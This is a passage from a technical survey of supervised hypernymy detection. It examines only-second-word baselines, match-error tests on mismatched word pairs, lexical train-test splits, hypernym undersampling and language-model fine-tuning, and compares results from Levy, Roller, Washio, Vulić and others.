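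A classifier that has learned something can still score below the always-yes value. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by accepting every pair. If it accepts c of n pairs at random, and a proportion p of the pairs are positive, its expected F1 is 2cp / (pn + c), which rises with c. This equals p when the classifier accepts as many pairs as there are positives (c = pn), and the always-yes value when it accepts them all (c = n). On Kotlerman 2010, random guessing can therefore score .299 or .461, depending only on how often the guess is yes. The .346 for word identities lies between the two, so F1 alone cannot show whether the classifier has no information or has some but accepts too few pairs.

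### The second word alone, on new vocabulary

Levy and colleagues next used a lexical split, so memorizing words could not help. On each dataset, they compared the best supervised classifier with the best only-y classifier and with cosine similarity, which needs no training except for a threshold they tuned on validation pairs.

| Dataset | Always yes | Best supervised | Only y | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
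| BLESS | .168 | .665 | .637 | .197 |
| Levy 2014 | .140 | .324 | .324 | .231 |
| Kotlerman 2010 | .461 | .408 | .375 | .461 |
| Turney 2014 | .704 | .696 | .649 | .642 |
| Baroni 2012 | .667 | .774 | .663 | .788 |

Levy and colleagues note that the best classifier beats only-y by less than five points on four of the five datasets. The comparison is again most informative on BLESS, where the best classifier is .497 above the always-yes value and only-y is .469 above it. The second word alone therefore yields 94% of the improvement. These test words are new, so the classifier has learned something general about category names and not just a list of them.

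The exact tie on Levy 2014 may be an artefact. Levy and colleagues searched for the best classifier among four inputs (concat, diff, only-x and only-y), so the winner on this dataset may have been the only-y classifier itself. Their linear SVMs reached .229 with concat and .219 with diff in a separate comparison, which makes this more likely. Both scores in the tie would then come from the same classifier, and the tie would show that adding x did not help.

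On Kotlerman 2010 and Turney 2014, both the best classifier and only-y score below the always-yes value, and two classifiers that have learned little will also have similar scores. The exact always-yes values depend on the share of positive pairs in the test portions, and the lexical split discards about half of all pairs. On Turney 2014, the always-yes value would equal the best classifier's .696 if 53.4% of the test pairs were positive instead of 54.4%. On Kotlerman 2010, the share would have to fall further, from 29.9% to 25.6%, for the two to be equal.

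Baroni 2012 is the exception to the pattern. Only-y scores .663 on it, about the same as accepting every pair, while the best classifier scores .774, so the first word clearly contributes something.

In this comparison, cosine similarity beats the best supervised classifier on two of the five datasets, which Levy and colleagues present as further evidence against supervision. The win on Kotlerman 2010 is doubtful because cosine's score, .461, matches the always-yes score to three decimals. Tuning may have lowered the threshold until cosine accepted every pair, as the theorem of Lipton and colleagues predicts for a score with no information about the label. The match could also be a coincidence, since accepting every pair would produce it only if the test pairs had the same share of positives as the full set.

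Cosine beats only the classifiers in this comparison on Baroni 2012. Levy and colleagues also trained two SVMs with other kernels that score above .84 there. Cosine's result also depends heavily on how the dataset was made. Two thirds of the negatives are shuffled pairs, which cosine can reject because their words are mostly unrelated. It cannot separate the reversed pairs from the true ones, because it gives *pope* and *leader* the same value whichever is treated as the broader term. Even so, if it accepted all true and reversed pairs and rejected all shuffled ones, its precision would be about .75 and its F1 about .86.

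### What a matching score leaves open

Levy and colleagues inferred from the small gaps between only-y and the best classifiers that the classifiers ignore most of the information in x. The scores do not establish this. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a baseline trained on part of the input is a different model. Its score shows that this part predicts the label, but not how a model trained on the whole input arrives at its answers.

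Suppose a test set has four pairs (x, y): the true pairs (banana, fruit) and (car, vehicle), and the false pairs (banana, apple) and (car, wheel). The rules "accept if y is a category name" and "accept if y is a hypernym of x" both label all four correctly. A classifier that sees only y can learn only the first rule. A classifier that sees both words might learn either rule and would get the same score. The two rules disagree on (banana, vehicle), but BLESS has no negatives of that kind. A linear classifier cannot learn the second rule in general, but the quadratic SVMs that Levy and colleagues also tried might be able to.

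In the BLESS results of Weeds and colleagues, the concat classifier did use x, and this made it less accurate on new words. It scored .68. If it had ignored x, it would have set the weights on x to zero and become the only-y classifier, which scored .75. With little training data, the extra coordinates probably gave it more opportunities to fit chance patterns in the training pairs.

The same problem occurs in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports or contradicts another (the hypothesis). Classifiers trained on hypotheses alone do better than chance, partly because words such as *sleeping* and *cat* are common in contradictions. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), by Srikanth and Rudinger, tested whether full models rely on such cues. They took examples that a partial-input baseline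 had labelled correctly and edited the context so that the correct label changed. The full models could use the new context to override the cue. Elazar and colleagues tested more models and datasets and got more mixed results, with reliance on part of the input depending mostly on the data. Neither result transfers directly to word pairs, since these models are far more flexible than a linear SVM. But both results show that an only-y score can be high even when the full model uses all of its input.

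A poor baseline score does not show that a dataset is sound, either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by hiding the label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither code word identifies the label alone, so a baseline given one sentence can do no better than chance, while a model given both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence. Baroni 2012 has a naturally occurring version of this flaw. Only-y does no better on it than accepting every pair. Yet cosine similarity, which uses both words but cannot represent the direction of the relation, scores .788, above the .774 of the best supervised classifier in the same comparison.

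## Tests on mismatched pairs, and training on them

A direct way to test how a trained classifier uses both words is to change one word of a true pair and check whether the classifier still accepts the pair. A baseline that sees only the second word does not test how the classifier uses the first. Levy and colleagues recombined the words of true pairs, and their classifiers accepted pairs such as (banana, vehicle) nearly as often as true ones. Other researchers found the same with other classifiers, and some then used mismatched pairs as negatives in training. This makes classifiers reject more pairs, but a classifier that scores the two words separately cannot learn from it which words belong together.

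### The match-error test

Levy and colleagues ran the test on lexical splits, so their classifiers had seen none of the test words in training. It has four steps:

1. Take the true pairs in the test set.
2. Join every first word in these pairs to every second word.
3. Remove the pairs that were in the original list. The rest are the mismatched pairs.
4. Run the classifier on a sample of the mismatched pairs, since there are too many to use them all.

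Match error is the share of this sample that the classifier accepts. Suppose the true pairs are (banana, fruit), (car, vehicle) and (robin, bird). Recombining them gives nine pairs, six of which are mismatched. A classifier that accepts all three true pairs and five of the six mismatched ones has a recall of 1.0 and a match error of .83.

Levy and colleagues plotted match error against recall for all their configurations on all five datasets, and fitted the line

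match error = 0.935 · recall.

At a recall of .80, the line gives a match error of .75, far above the minimum of about .32 that the four-pair proof establishes.

If a classifier accepted true and mismatched pairs at the same rate, its acceptance of a pair would carry no information about whether the words belong together. With a slope of 0.935, the two rates are nearly equal. In a pool with equal numbers of true and mismatched pairs, 52% of the pairs the classifier accepts would be true, compared with 50% of pairs picked at random.

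A classifier can accept true and mismatched pairs at equal rates and still use x. Every first word in a mismatched pair is also the first word of some true pair, so a classifier that separately checks whether x looks like an instance and whether y looks like a category will accept both kinds of pair at similar rates. Levy and colleagues proposed that their classifiers make both checks, but that the check on x is weaker.

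The single line also obscures differences between classifiers and datasets. Two of the four inputs that Levy and colleagues tested were only-x and only-y. If "all configurations" includes them, up to half of the points come from classifiers that could not compare the two words. The slope also doesn't show whether match error was lower on Baroni 2012, where the training negatives include shuffled pairs, than on BLESS, where they do not.

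### Mislabelled pairs and repeated hypernyms

Levy and colleagues count every mismatched pair as false, although they say only that such pairs are "likely to be false". Some of these pairs must be true. In their medical dataset many words entail *symptom*, so pairing *symptom* with a new first word may well produce another true pair. *Object* causes the same problem in BLESS, because it applies to nearly all the concrete nouns there.

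To guard against this when they made negatives by shuffling, Baroni and colleagues dropped twenty hypernyms that each had more than 180 hyponyms and checked the shuffled noun pairs by hand. They also shuffled phrase-noun pairs to produce negatives such as (big cat, dog), and the check removed only 2 of those 1,246 pairs. But *dog* is a specific word that rarely applies to something else by accident, and accidental matches are probably more common with category names.

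A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Let q be the share of mismatched pairs that are really true, and suppose the classifier accepts those at its usual recall r. If it accepts the genuinely false ones at a rate f, the measured match error is

m = q · r + (1 − q) · f.

With m = 0.935r and q = 0.2, f is 0.92r. So even if one in five mismatched pairs were true, the classifiers would still accept false ones at almost the same rate as true ones. The assumption matters more for a better classifier. If m were 0.3r, the same q would give f = 0.125r, and most of the answers counted as errors would be correct.

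Repeated hypernyms cause a different problem, since they can make match error lower than recall even when a classifier ignores x. Recall counts *animal* once for every true pair it occurs in, whereas the recombination joins each distinct second word to each first word once. Suppose there are ten true pairs with ten different first words, and the second word is *animal* in six of them and a different hypernym in each of the other four, one of which is *fruit*. An only-y classifier that accepts only *animal* and *fruit* has a recall of .70. It accepts 13 of the 40 mismatched pairs (4 with *animal* and 9 with *fruit*), so its match error is .33. A gap between the two rates is therefore weak evidence that a classifier compares the words, and the small gap that Levy and colleagues found may not reflect any comparison.

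### Mismatched pairs in BLESS

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg ran a similar test in *Hypernyms under Siege*, released as a preprint in 2016 and published in 2017. They trained logistic regressions to separate the hypernym pairs in BLESS from its random noun pairs, using 90% of the pairs for training and 10% for testing. The best one used concat with ready-made word2vec embeddings.

They then changed the test set but not the classifier. For each true pair (x₁, y₁), they took the second word y₂ of another true pair, made sure that (x₁, y₂) was not already in the dataset, and labelled the new pair as random. This added 139 pairs, including (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). The classifier accepted 121 of them, or 87%.

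The main results are given as average precision at 100, which is calculated from the 100 test pairs the classifier scores highest. For each true pair among them, precision is the share of true pairs from the top of the ranking down to that pair. Average precision is the mean of these shares. The classifier scored .995 on the original test set and .575 on the changed one.

How far the score falls depends on how many mismatched pairs are added. A tenth of the 1,337 hypernym pairs in BLESS is about 134, so the changed test set had roughly one mismatched pair for each true one. A classifier that ranked both the true and the mismatched pairs above the ordinary random pairs, but couldn't tell true from mismatched, would score about .5. The score of .575 is only a little better than that. With ten mismatched pairs for each true one, the same classifier would have scored far lower.

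The paper ran the same test on one unsupervised measure, cosWeeds, which had done best on the original task. This measure combines cosine similarity with a measure of how much of x's context also occurs with y. Its score rose from .818 to .882, which suggests that it ranked few of the mismatched pairs near the top. The rise cannot mean that cosWeeds separated the pairs better, since adding false pairs to a fixed ranking can only push true pairs down or leave them where they are. The rise may come from the cut-off at 100 or from how the calculation treats ties.

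This was an easy test for a similarity measure, because *salmon* and *weapon* occur in different contexts and the test set contained no co-hyponyms. The best unsupervised measure scored only .54 when separating hypernyms from all the other relations in BLESS at once.

Many of the wrongly accepted pairs ended in general words such as *animal*, *object* and *vehicle*, which occur in many true pairs, though some of the pairs ending in *object* were presumably true themselves. Training and test pairs could share words, so memorizing those hypernyms would be enough to produce this result. Memorization would not explain the match errors of Levy and colleagues, whose test words were all absent from training. Both results would follow if classifiers learn where category names lie in the vector space, as *Hypernyms under Siege* suggests with its example of *device* and *appliance*. Such a classifier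 would accept both (toaster, appliance) and (salmon, appliance) because *appliance* lies among the category names.

### Why taxonomies encourage this

*Undersampling Improves Hypernymy Prototypicality Learning* (Washio and Kato, 2018) separated two problems that earlier work had tended to treat as one. The first is that an additive classifier cannot represent the hypernymy relation. The second is that classifiers overfit to the particular hypernyms in their training data, which the algebra of an additive classifier does not explain.

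They traced the overfitting to the shape of the thesauri that supply the training pairs. A thesaurus is roughly a tree, in which a word can have dozens of hyponyms but only one or a few hypernyms. Pairs taken from it repeat the same second words over and over. Washio and Kato counted how often each word occurs in true pairs in the Baroni set (LEDS) and in two other collections, HyperLex and EVALution:

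| Dataset | Hypernym: mean | Hypernym: median | Hypernym: most | Hyponym: mean | Hyponym: most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperLex | 2.37 | 1 | 62 | 1.18 | 4 |
| EVALution | 2.73 | 1 | 71 | 1.54 | 7 |
| LEDS | 3.41 | 1 | 60 | 1.21 | 4 |

The typical hypernym occurs once, but a few, such as *food*, *animal* and *vehicle*, occur dozens of times. They hypothesize that the second words therefore share much more than being general, such as a connection to food or animals, while the first words share little. Training gives more weight to features that recur. This fits the algebra, in which the weights on y are a weighted sum of the second words' vectors. A vector that enters the sum sixty times can pull the weights toward itself and away from what category names have in common.

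Washio and Kato tested this by making the skew worse. They took the ten most frequent hypernyms in each training set and added more true pairs with them from WordNet. In the random split of HyperLex, for example, they added 607 pairs to the existing 1,616. Recall and F1 fell even though the added pairs were correct, while precision rose in all but one case. They had set the logistic regression to give true and false pairs equal total weight, so each new pair with a frequent hypernym such as *animal* reduced the weight of pairs with rarer hypernyms. The classifiers then missed those rarer hypernyms, as the hypothesis predicts.

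They also found correlations above .7 between a hypernym's frequency in the data and the average score of its pairs. On its own, this is weaker evidence, because a word with many hyponyms in a thesaurus is usually a general word, and a classifier that had learned to recognize general words would also score it highly.

Their remedy, lexical undersampling, caps each hypernym's frequency at the third quartile of all hypernym frequencies by randomly discarding the excess pairs. If the quartile were 3, *animal* would keep three of its sixty pairs. On EVALution, undersampling lowered the correlation for diff from .833 to .110. The words were as general as before, so repetition must have accounted for much of the original correlation.

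For concat on lexical splits, undersampling had these effects:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperLex | .700 → .667 | .605 → .741 | .649 → .702 |
| EVALution | .466 → .479 | .603 → .662 | .526 → .556 |
| LEDS | .821 → .769 | .608 → .699 | .699 → .733 |

Diff's F1 rose by .009 to .020. On random splits, where memorizing hypernyms helps, undersampling lowered F1 in five of six cases. Undersampling also made concat classifiers rely more on x, the first word. On HyperLex, the mean squared weight on the first word's coordinates rose from 49% to 67% of that on the second word's. Some of the gain in F1 may come from accepting more pairs, which tends to raise F1.

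Washio and Kato's method teaches a classifier to recognize category names better. It does not help with (banana, vehicle), and they do not claim that it does. Their earlier paper in Japanese, *分散表現を用いた語の上位下位関係の学習* (鷲尾 and 加藤, 2017), did measure match error. They trained a diff classifier on HyperLex and LEDS combined, using lexical splits, and compared two remedies. The first allowed each word to appear only once per slot among the true pairs. The second added three features to the classifier's input: the cosine similarity of x and y, a measure of how far the contexts of x fall within those of y, and the difference in how spread out the two words' contexts are.

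| Classifier | Recall | F1 | Match error | Match error / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | .752 | .735 | .393 | .52 |
| Each word once per slot | .820 | .748 | .467 | .57 |
| Added features | .783 | .761 | .236 | .30 |
| Both | .832 | .768 | .346 | .42 |

Limiting repetition improved F1 but increased match error. The classifier got better at recognizing category names, and it also recognized them in mismatched pairs. Only the added features, two of which depend on x and y jointly, reduced match error. The ratio for plain diff is already well below 0.935. A diff classifier can get a ratio this low without detecting whether the words are related, by rejecting mismatched pairs whose second word is no broader than the first.

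The Japanese paper also compared training sets. A concat classifier trained on the BLESS pairs of Weeds and colleagues, where hypernyms recur, had a recall of .113 on new words from HyperLex. Its recall was .702 when trained on their WordNet pairs, where no word appears twice in the same position. The two sets differ in more than repetition, since BLESS covers only concrete nouns from 17 classes. Training on the WordNet pairs also gave an F1 of .589, which is not much above the .541 from accepting every test pair.

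### Adding mismatched pairs to the training data

BLESS does not penalize a classifier for accepting mismatched pairs such as (banana, vehicle). Adding such pairs to the training set and labeling them false cannot teach an additive classifier to reject them while accepting the true pairs. As the algebra showed, when the only negatives are a complete shuffle of the true pairs, a logistic regression fits best by giving every pair the same score, regardless of the words. Changing the number of mismatched pairs while keeping their proportions the same only determines whether it accepts or rejects every pair.

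Real training sets also contain other negatives, so the classifier can still learn which words look like category names. The mismatched pairs then lower the scores of those words with every partner. If training lowers b(vehicle) so that the classifier rejects (banana, vehicle), the score of (car, vehicle) falls by the same amount. Recall and match error therefore tend to fall together, as the classifier accepts fewer pairs of both kinds without learning the relation.

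Washio and Kato encountered an extreme case of this. Many of the negatives in LEDS are mismatched pairs, and undersampling removes only true pairs, so afterwards the most frequent hypernyms occurred in more false pairs than true ones. For concat, the correlation between a hypernym's frequency and its pairs' scores went from .710 to −.551. The classifier had evidently learned that a word like *animal* in the second slot indicates a false pair, whatever the first word is.

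Non-additive classifiers can benefit more from such negatives. Santus and colleagues trained their random forest on them. Only one of the forest's nine measurements compares the two words, by the overlap between their most typical contexts. Before retraining, the forest classified a large share of the mismatched pairs as hypernyms, and all of them when they were made from exactly the words in its hypernym training pairs. Santus and colleagues then added 3,200 mismatched pairs, labelled random, to their 9,600 training and test pairs. In the new cross-validation, the forest misclassified only 576 of the 6,400 random pairs as hypernyms. Even if all 576 were mismatched pairs, its match error would be 18%.

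The F1 for sorting pairs into hypernyms, co-hyponyms and random pairs fell from 90.7 to 84. *ROOT13* (Santus, Lenci and colleagues, 2016), a shorter paper on a version of the system with thirteen features, says that such training removed the effect "without any sensible loss in accuracy", but gives no figures for it. A loss of 6.7 points is hard to call negligible. However, the second F1 score comes from a different test set, which is harder because it includes the mismatched pairs, so the loss does not show how much worse the forest became on the original pairs.

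To reach an overall F1 of 84, the forest must have distinguished many true pairs from mismatched ones, not just accepted fewer pairs overall. If it had accepted true pairs no more often than mismatched ones, its recall on hypernyms would have been at most 18%, and its overall F1 would have been near 70 by a rough calculation. The measure of shared contexts may have been enough to distinguish the pairs, since the words in a mismatched pair are usually dissimilar. But the training and test pairs shared words, so the forest might also have learned which particular words go together.

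In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) trained a separate SVM with a Gaussian kernel for each of nine relations, including hypernymy, meronymy and verb tenses. The input was the difference between the two words' vectors. For every true pair, they added two negatives, a reversed pair and a shuffled pair, in which another word from the same relation replaced one of the two words. In the hypernym data, they kept the hypernym and replaced the hyponym. They added random word pairs only to the test set, where these made up half of the pairs.

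| Relation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | .95 → .99 | .92 → .84 | .93 → .91 |
| Meronymy | .13 → .95 | .96 → .84 | .24 → .89 |
| Collective nouns, as in (army, ants) | .43 → .97 | .74 → .41 | .55 → .57 |

Training on the negatives greatly improved the precision of the meronymy classifier, which had been accepting pairs like (series, radio). The hypernymy classifier already rejected most random pairs, so it had little precision to gain, and it lost eight points of recall. Part of that loss may be due to mislabelled negatives. Replacing *dog* in (dog, animal) with another hyponym from the data can produce (cat, animal), and Vylomova and colleagues describe no step that removes such pairs.

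They then repeated the experiment on lexical splits and gradually added more random pairs to the test set, up to five times the number of related pairs. The precision of the ordinary classifiers dropped quickly, while that of the classifiers trained with constructed negatives dropped only a little. Recall was much lower with the constructed negatives and stayed about the same throughout. F1 was higher with them at the largest number of random pairs.

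Which of two classifiers gets the higher F1 score can depend on the proportion of random pairs in the test set. Suppose one classifier accepts 90% of true pairs and 20% of random ones, and a more cautious one accepts 60% and 1%. With one random pair for each true pair, their F1 scores are .86 and .75. With five random pairs for each true pair, the same classifiers score .62 and .73. A higher F1 on a test set full of random pairs may therefore reflect the test set more than what training achieved.

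Vylomova and colleagues used SVMs whose kernel depends on the distance between the two words' vectors, so the SVMs are not additive and could have learned to reject pairs of dissimilar words. But a classifier can reject most random pairs without comparing the words, because few random words look like category names. The higher precision and lower recall may therefore mean that the classifiers learned something about the relation, or only that they accept fewer pairs. Vylomova and colleagues did not test this by setting the classifiers trained with and without the negatives to the same recall and comparing their match errors on new words.

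## Test sets that share no words with the training set

To rule out memorization, Levy et al., Roller et al. and Weeds et al. kept the words in the test pairs out of the training pairs, and scores on BLESS fell sharply. Memorization may not account for the whole drop, because removing shared words also shrinks the training set and changes which pairs end up in the test set. Few experiments have separated these effects.

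### Dividing the vocabulary

Levy and colleagues made their lexical splits in four steps:

1. Assign every word at random to a training side or a test side.
2. Train on the pairs whose words are both on the training side.
3. Test on the pairs whose words are both on the test side.
4. Discard the pairs with one word on each side.

Pairing each of *dog*, *cat*, *car* and *bus* with both *animal* and *vehicle* gives eight pairs. If *dog*, *car* and *animal* are reserved for training and the other three words for testing, the training set is (dog, animal) and (car, animal), and the test set is (cat, vehicle) and (bus, vehicle). The other four pairs contain one word from each group, so the split discards half of the data, including the true pairs (cat, animal) and (car, vehicle).

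Dividing the words evenly and randomly between training and testing loses about half of the pairs in any large dataset, because a pair's two words land on different sides about half the time. Levy and colleagues did lose about half of each dataset. If a share s of the words goes to training, the split keeps on average s² of the pairs for training and (1 − s)² for testing. With 70% of the words in training, those shares are 49% and 9%, so the split loses only 42% of the pairs but leaves a small test set.

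Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, split the vocabulary into three parts, for training, validation and testing. Validation pairs are used to choose a classifier's settings, such as how strongly to penalize large weights. Levy and colleagues had taken their validation pairs from the training side. Shwartz and colleagues noticed that this favors settings that let the classifier memorize training words, since the validation pairs contain those words. The classifier then does badly on the test pairs. They give no figures for the effect. If it is large, the lexical-split scores of Levy and colleagues understate what their classifiers could have achieved, and poor settings may explain some of the cases where the classifiers scored below cosine similarity.

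Giving the validation set its own vocabulary as well means discarding more pairs. Shwartz and colleagues aimed for 70% of the remaining pairs in training, 25% in testing and 5% in validation. Assigning words at random in the proportions that produce this split would be expected to keep 41% of the original pairs, close to the 40% they kept.

### Holding out one word, or cutting a graph

On BLESS, Roller and colleagues set aside all the pairs of one of the 200 nouns. From the pairs of the other 199 nouns, they removed any that contained a word paired with the held-out noun. They trained on the rest and tested on the pairs they had set aside. They repeated this for every noun, so they tested every pair once.

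How much training data is lost by removing the overlapping pairs depends on the dataset. BLESS loses a lot because similar nouns share many of their related words. In the Baroni 2012 set, Roller and colleagues held out one hyponym at a time. Each hyponym has only two pairs on average, so a round usually removes little, but the method takes more computation because it requires a new classifier for each of 1,376 hyponyms.

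Another option is to divide the vocabulary once but choose the division carefully. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 4,000 pairs based on THINGS, a database of everyday objects. It treated each word as a node in a graph and each pair as an edge, then applied the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, which swaps nodes between two groups to reduce the number of edges between them. Only the pairs that still connected the two groups were discarded. This left 2,676 training pairs and 419 test pairs, about 77% of the data, with no words shared between the two sets. Assigning words at random, with the same ratio of training to test pairs, would keep about 59%.

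Two groups of words with few pairs between them probably concern different subjects, so a side effect of the algorithm is that the test set requires a classifier to handle new subjects as well as new words.

The table also includes HyperLex, the dataset that Washio and Kato used. Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) published it with both a random and a lexical split so that later results would be comparable.

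| Dataset | Split | Training | Validation | Test | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shwartz et al., from WordNet and other databases | random | 49,475 | 3,534 | 17,670 | all |
| | lexical | 20,335 | 1,350 | 6,610 | 40% |
| HyperLex | random | 1,831 | 130 | 655 | all |
| | lexical | 1,133 | 85 | 269 | 57% |
| THINGS pairs | random | 3,000 | | 1,000 | nearly all |
| | lexical | 2,676 | | 419 | 77% |

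### How far the scores fall

Roller and colleagues measured the accuracy of both their classifiers on BLESS with and without shared words.

| Classifier | Shared words | No shared words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concat | .98 | .76 | .22 |
| Diff with squared differences | .90 | .84 | .06 |

The order of the two classifiers reverses, so choosing between them with a random split would have meant picking the one that does worse on new words. Roller and colleagues concluded that concat had been memorizing. Their comparison does not show that the concat input caused this, because they used logistic regression for diff but an SVM with a cubic kernel for concat. The SVM can fit much more complicated patterns in the training pairs, whatever the input.

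On BLESS, Levy and colleagues' best F1 was .295 lower with a lexical split than with a random one, while on the other four datasets the difference was between .028 and .051. The comparison is not exact, because on the random split the classifiers also received the identity of y as a separate input, which made memorizing easier. Still, the drop was largest on BLESS because memorizing had helped most there.

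The HyperLex experiments used ratings instead of yes-or-no labels. At least ten people rated each of the 2,616 pairs from 0 to 10 for how much the first word is a type of the second. Vulić and colleagues trained linear regressions to predict these ratings from concat, from diff or from the two vectors multiplied coordinate by coordinate. They used ordinary least squares and ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and measured how well the predictions ranked the pairs. Every regression beat the cosine similarity of the same vectors with a random split, but nearly all of the least-squares models and many of the ridge models did not beat it with the lexical split.

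Vulić and colleagues got the highest scores on the lexical split when they multiplied the two words' vectors, using embeddings specialized for similarity. This is consistent with the fact that, of the three inputs, only the products let a linear model depend on both words jointly.

To illustrate memorization, Vulić and colleagues list some predictions of regressions trained on concat:

| Pair | People | Least squares | Ridge |
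|---|---|---|---|
| (mammal, animal) | 10.0 | 7.14 | 7.43 |
| (rib, animal) | 0.35 | 6.94 | 7.08 |
| (plant, animal) | 0.13 | 6.95 | 7.39 |
| (foot, plant) | 0.42 | 7.86 | 6.05 |
| (dinner, food) | 4.85 | 9.36 | 8.63 |

People rate *mammal* almost ten points higher than *plant* as a type of animal. The gap is 0.19 in the least-squares model and 0.04 in the ridge model. Because both models are additive, these gaps would be the same with any other second word. For example, the least-squares model would also rate (mammal, vehicle) 0.19 above (plant, vehicle).

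The examples show clearly that the regressions do not relate the two words to each other. They are weaker evidence of memorization, because a regression that had learned to recognize category names in general would produce the same scores.

Rodriguez and colleagues instead measured how consistent a language model's answers are. They asked the model to continue a sentence such as "A poodle is a kind of", and separately asked whether a poodle is a mammal. Their score is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the model's confidence in *mammal* as a continuation and its confidence in *yes*. Their method, RankAlign, trains the model so that ranking pairs by its confidence in *yes* gives the same order as ranking them by its confidence in the continuation. They compared RankAlign with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, using the small model Gemma-2-2B. They also tried a split that separates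 only the hypernyms. The dataset has just 44 hypernyms, so they chose ten by hand to reserve for testing.

| Split | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | RankAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.4 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| No shared hypernyms | 81.8 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| No shared words | 75.9 | 82.2 | 93.3 |

RankAlign's gain thus carries over to new words almost completely. The gain is in consistency, though, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to both questions would also score well. RankAlign learns from the model's own rankings and not from the correct labels, so the model has little opportunity to memorize which words are correct hypernyms. Ordinary fine-tuning does use the correct labels, and its results are less stable than they appear in the table. Among true pairs only, it lowered the correlation from 54.8 to 40.0 on the random split and from 53.0 to 4.0 on the split with no shared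 words.

### Why a score falls

A classifier may score lower on a lexical split because it relied on memorized words, because it had too few training examples, or both. Shwartz and colleagues trained on 59% fewer pairs in their lexical split than in their random one, and Vulić and colleagues on 38% fewer. Most classifiers get worse with that much less data, even if they never memorize anything. Training on a random split cut down to the same number of pairs would measure this effect. Neither group reports such a run, nor do Levy and colleagues.

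A lexical split also changes the mix of test pairs. All the remaining pairs for a hypernym such as *animal* end up in the same set, so the training and test sets can contain different kinds of pairs. In HyperLex's random split, pairs rated 8 or higher make up 32% of both the training and the test set. In the lexical split, they make up 37% of the training set and 23% of the test set, while verb pairs make up 13% of the training set and 26% of the test set.

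Methods that learn nothing from the training pairs can show whether the test sets themselves differ, because a change in their scores cannot come from memorization or from the amount of training data. In HyperLex, a measure based on word frequency fell from a correlation of .299 on the random test set to .199 on the lexical one, while a measure based on distance in WordNet rose from .189 to .255. The lexical test set was therefore harder for one measure and easier for the other. Similarly, Rodriguez and colleagues' model, before any training, scored 5.4 points higher on the test set with new hypernyms than on the random one.

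The most striking case is in the data of Shwartz and colleagues, where the F1 of the best supervised classifier fell from .746 to .637. The F1 of SLQS, an unsupervised measure that compares how informative the two words' typical contexts are, fell slightly more, from .589 to .464. SLQS cannot memorize words, since its only adjustable settings are a threshold and the number of contexts it considers. Those settings may have suited the lexical test set poorly. But because a method that cannot memorize dropped this much, the supervised classifier's drop is poor evidence of memorization.

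Some of these differences may be due to chance. With 269 test pairs, a correlation of about .2 has a standard error of roughly .06, and a different random split of the words could put *animal* or *food* in the other set. Repeating the experiment with several random splits would show how much the scores vary. Roller and colleagues' method depends less on chance because it tests every noun in turn.

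The pairs that a lexical split discards could help separate the other causes. Most contain a word from the test side, so a researcher can use them to build a training set that shares words with the lexical test set and is no larger than the lexical training set. Suppose a full random split has 50,000 training pairs and the lexical split has 20,000. The F1 scores below are invented.

| Training pairs | Test set | F1 | Cause of the fall from the row above |
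|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, random | random | .90 | |
| 20,000, random | random | .86 | less training data |
| 20,000, sharing words with the test set | lexical | .80 | different test pairs |
| 20,000, sharing no words | lexical | .68 | no shared words |

Here the loss of shared words accounts for only .12 of the total drop of .22. The third and fourth training sets would need the same proportions of true pairs and of each kind of negative; otherwise, the last comparison would again mix two causes. HyperLex would allow something close to this, because its lexical split discards 1,129 pairs and leaves 1,133 for training.

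Even the .12 difference between the last two rows reflects more than memorization, since pairs that share words with the test set are also the most relevant training data. Repeating both rows with random vectors, as Weeds and colleagues did for other splits, would show how much of the difference word identity alone can explain.

### What a lexical split lets through

A lexical split compares words as strings, so *beverage* can appear in the training set and *drink* in the test set without the two sets sharing a word. If *beverage* is a frequent hypernym in training, a classifier can still give *drink* nearly the score it learned for *beverage*. The same can happen with *device* and *appliance*.

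Phrases that share a word cause a similar problem. A random division of the THINGS hypernyms could have put *tool* in the training set and *garden tool* in the test set. Rodriguez and colleagues chose their ten test hypernyms by hand, kept *tool*, *kitchen tool* and *garden tool* on the same side, and checked that the test hypernyms overlapped little in meaning with the others. Checking by hand is practical for 44 hypernyms. For a larger vocabulary, a researcher could group words by the similarity of their vectors and assign whole groups to one side. BLESS already divides its nouns into 17 classes, so a researcher could also hold out all the birds or all the vehicles.

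Separating the vocabulary, however strictly, does not prevent a classifier from recognizing category names in general. That was enough for the only-y classifier, which sees only the second word of each pair, to come close to the best score on new words in BLESS. Ruling this out requires mismatched pairs such as (banana, vehicle), in which the second word is a category name but not a category the first word belongs to.

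### Co-hyponyms left in the training data

Many experiments keep only the narrower words in the test set out of training. A program that has to name a hypernym for *tiger* then never sees *tiger* in training, but it may see *lion* with the answer *big cat*. Sadkovskii, Loukachevitch and Grishin (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Hypernym Discovery Task*, argue that such co-hyponyms leak the answer and that researchers should remove them from the training set too. A full lexical split would already prevent this leak, because *big cat* could not occur in both the training set and the test set.

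They fine-tuned LLaMA-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on hyponym-hypernym pairs from WordNet. They then tested it on 1,500 English terms from a 2018 competition, each with a list of accepted hypernyms. The model produces a list of guesses for each term and gets 1 point if the first correct guess is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on. The average over all terms, multiplied by 100, is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

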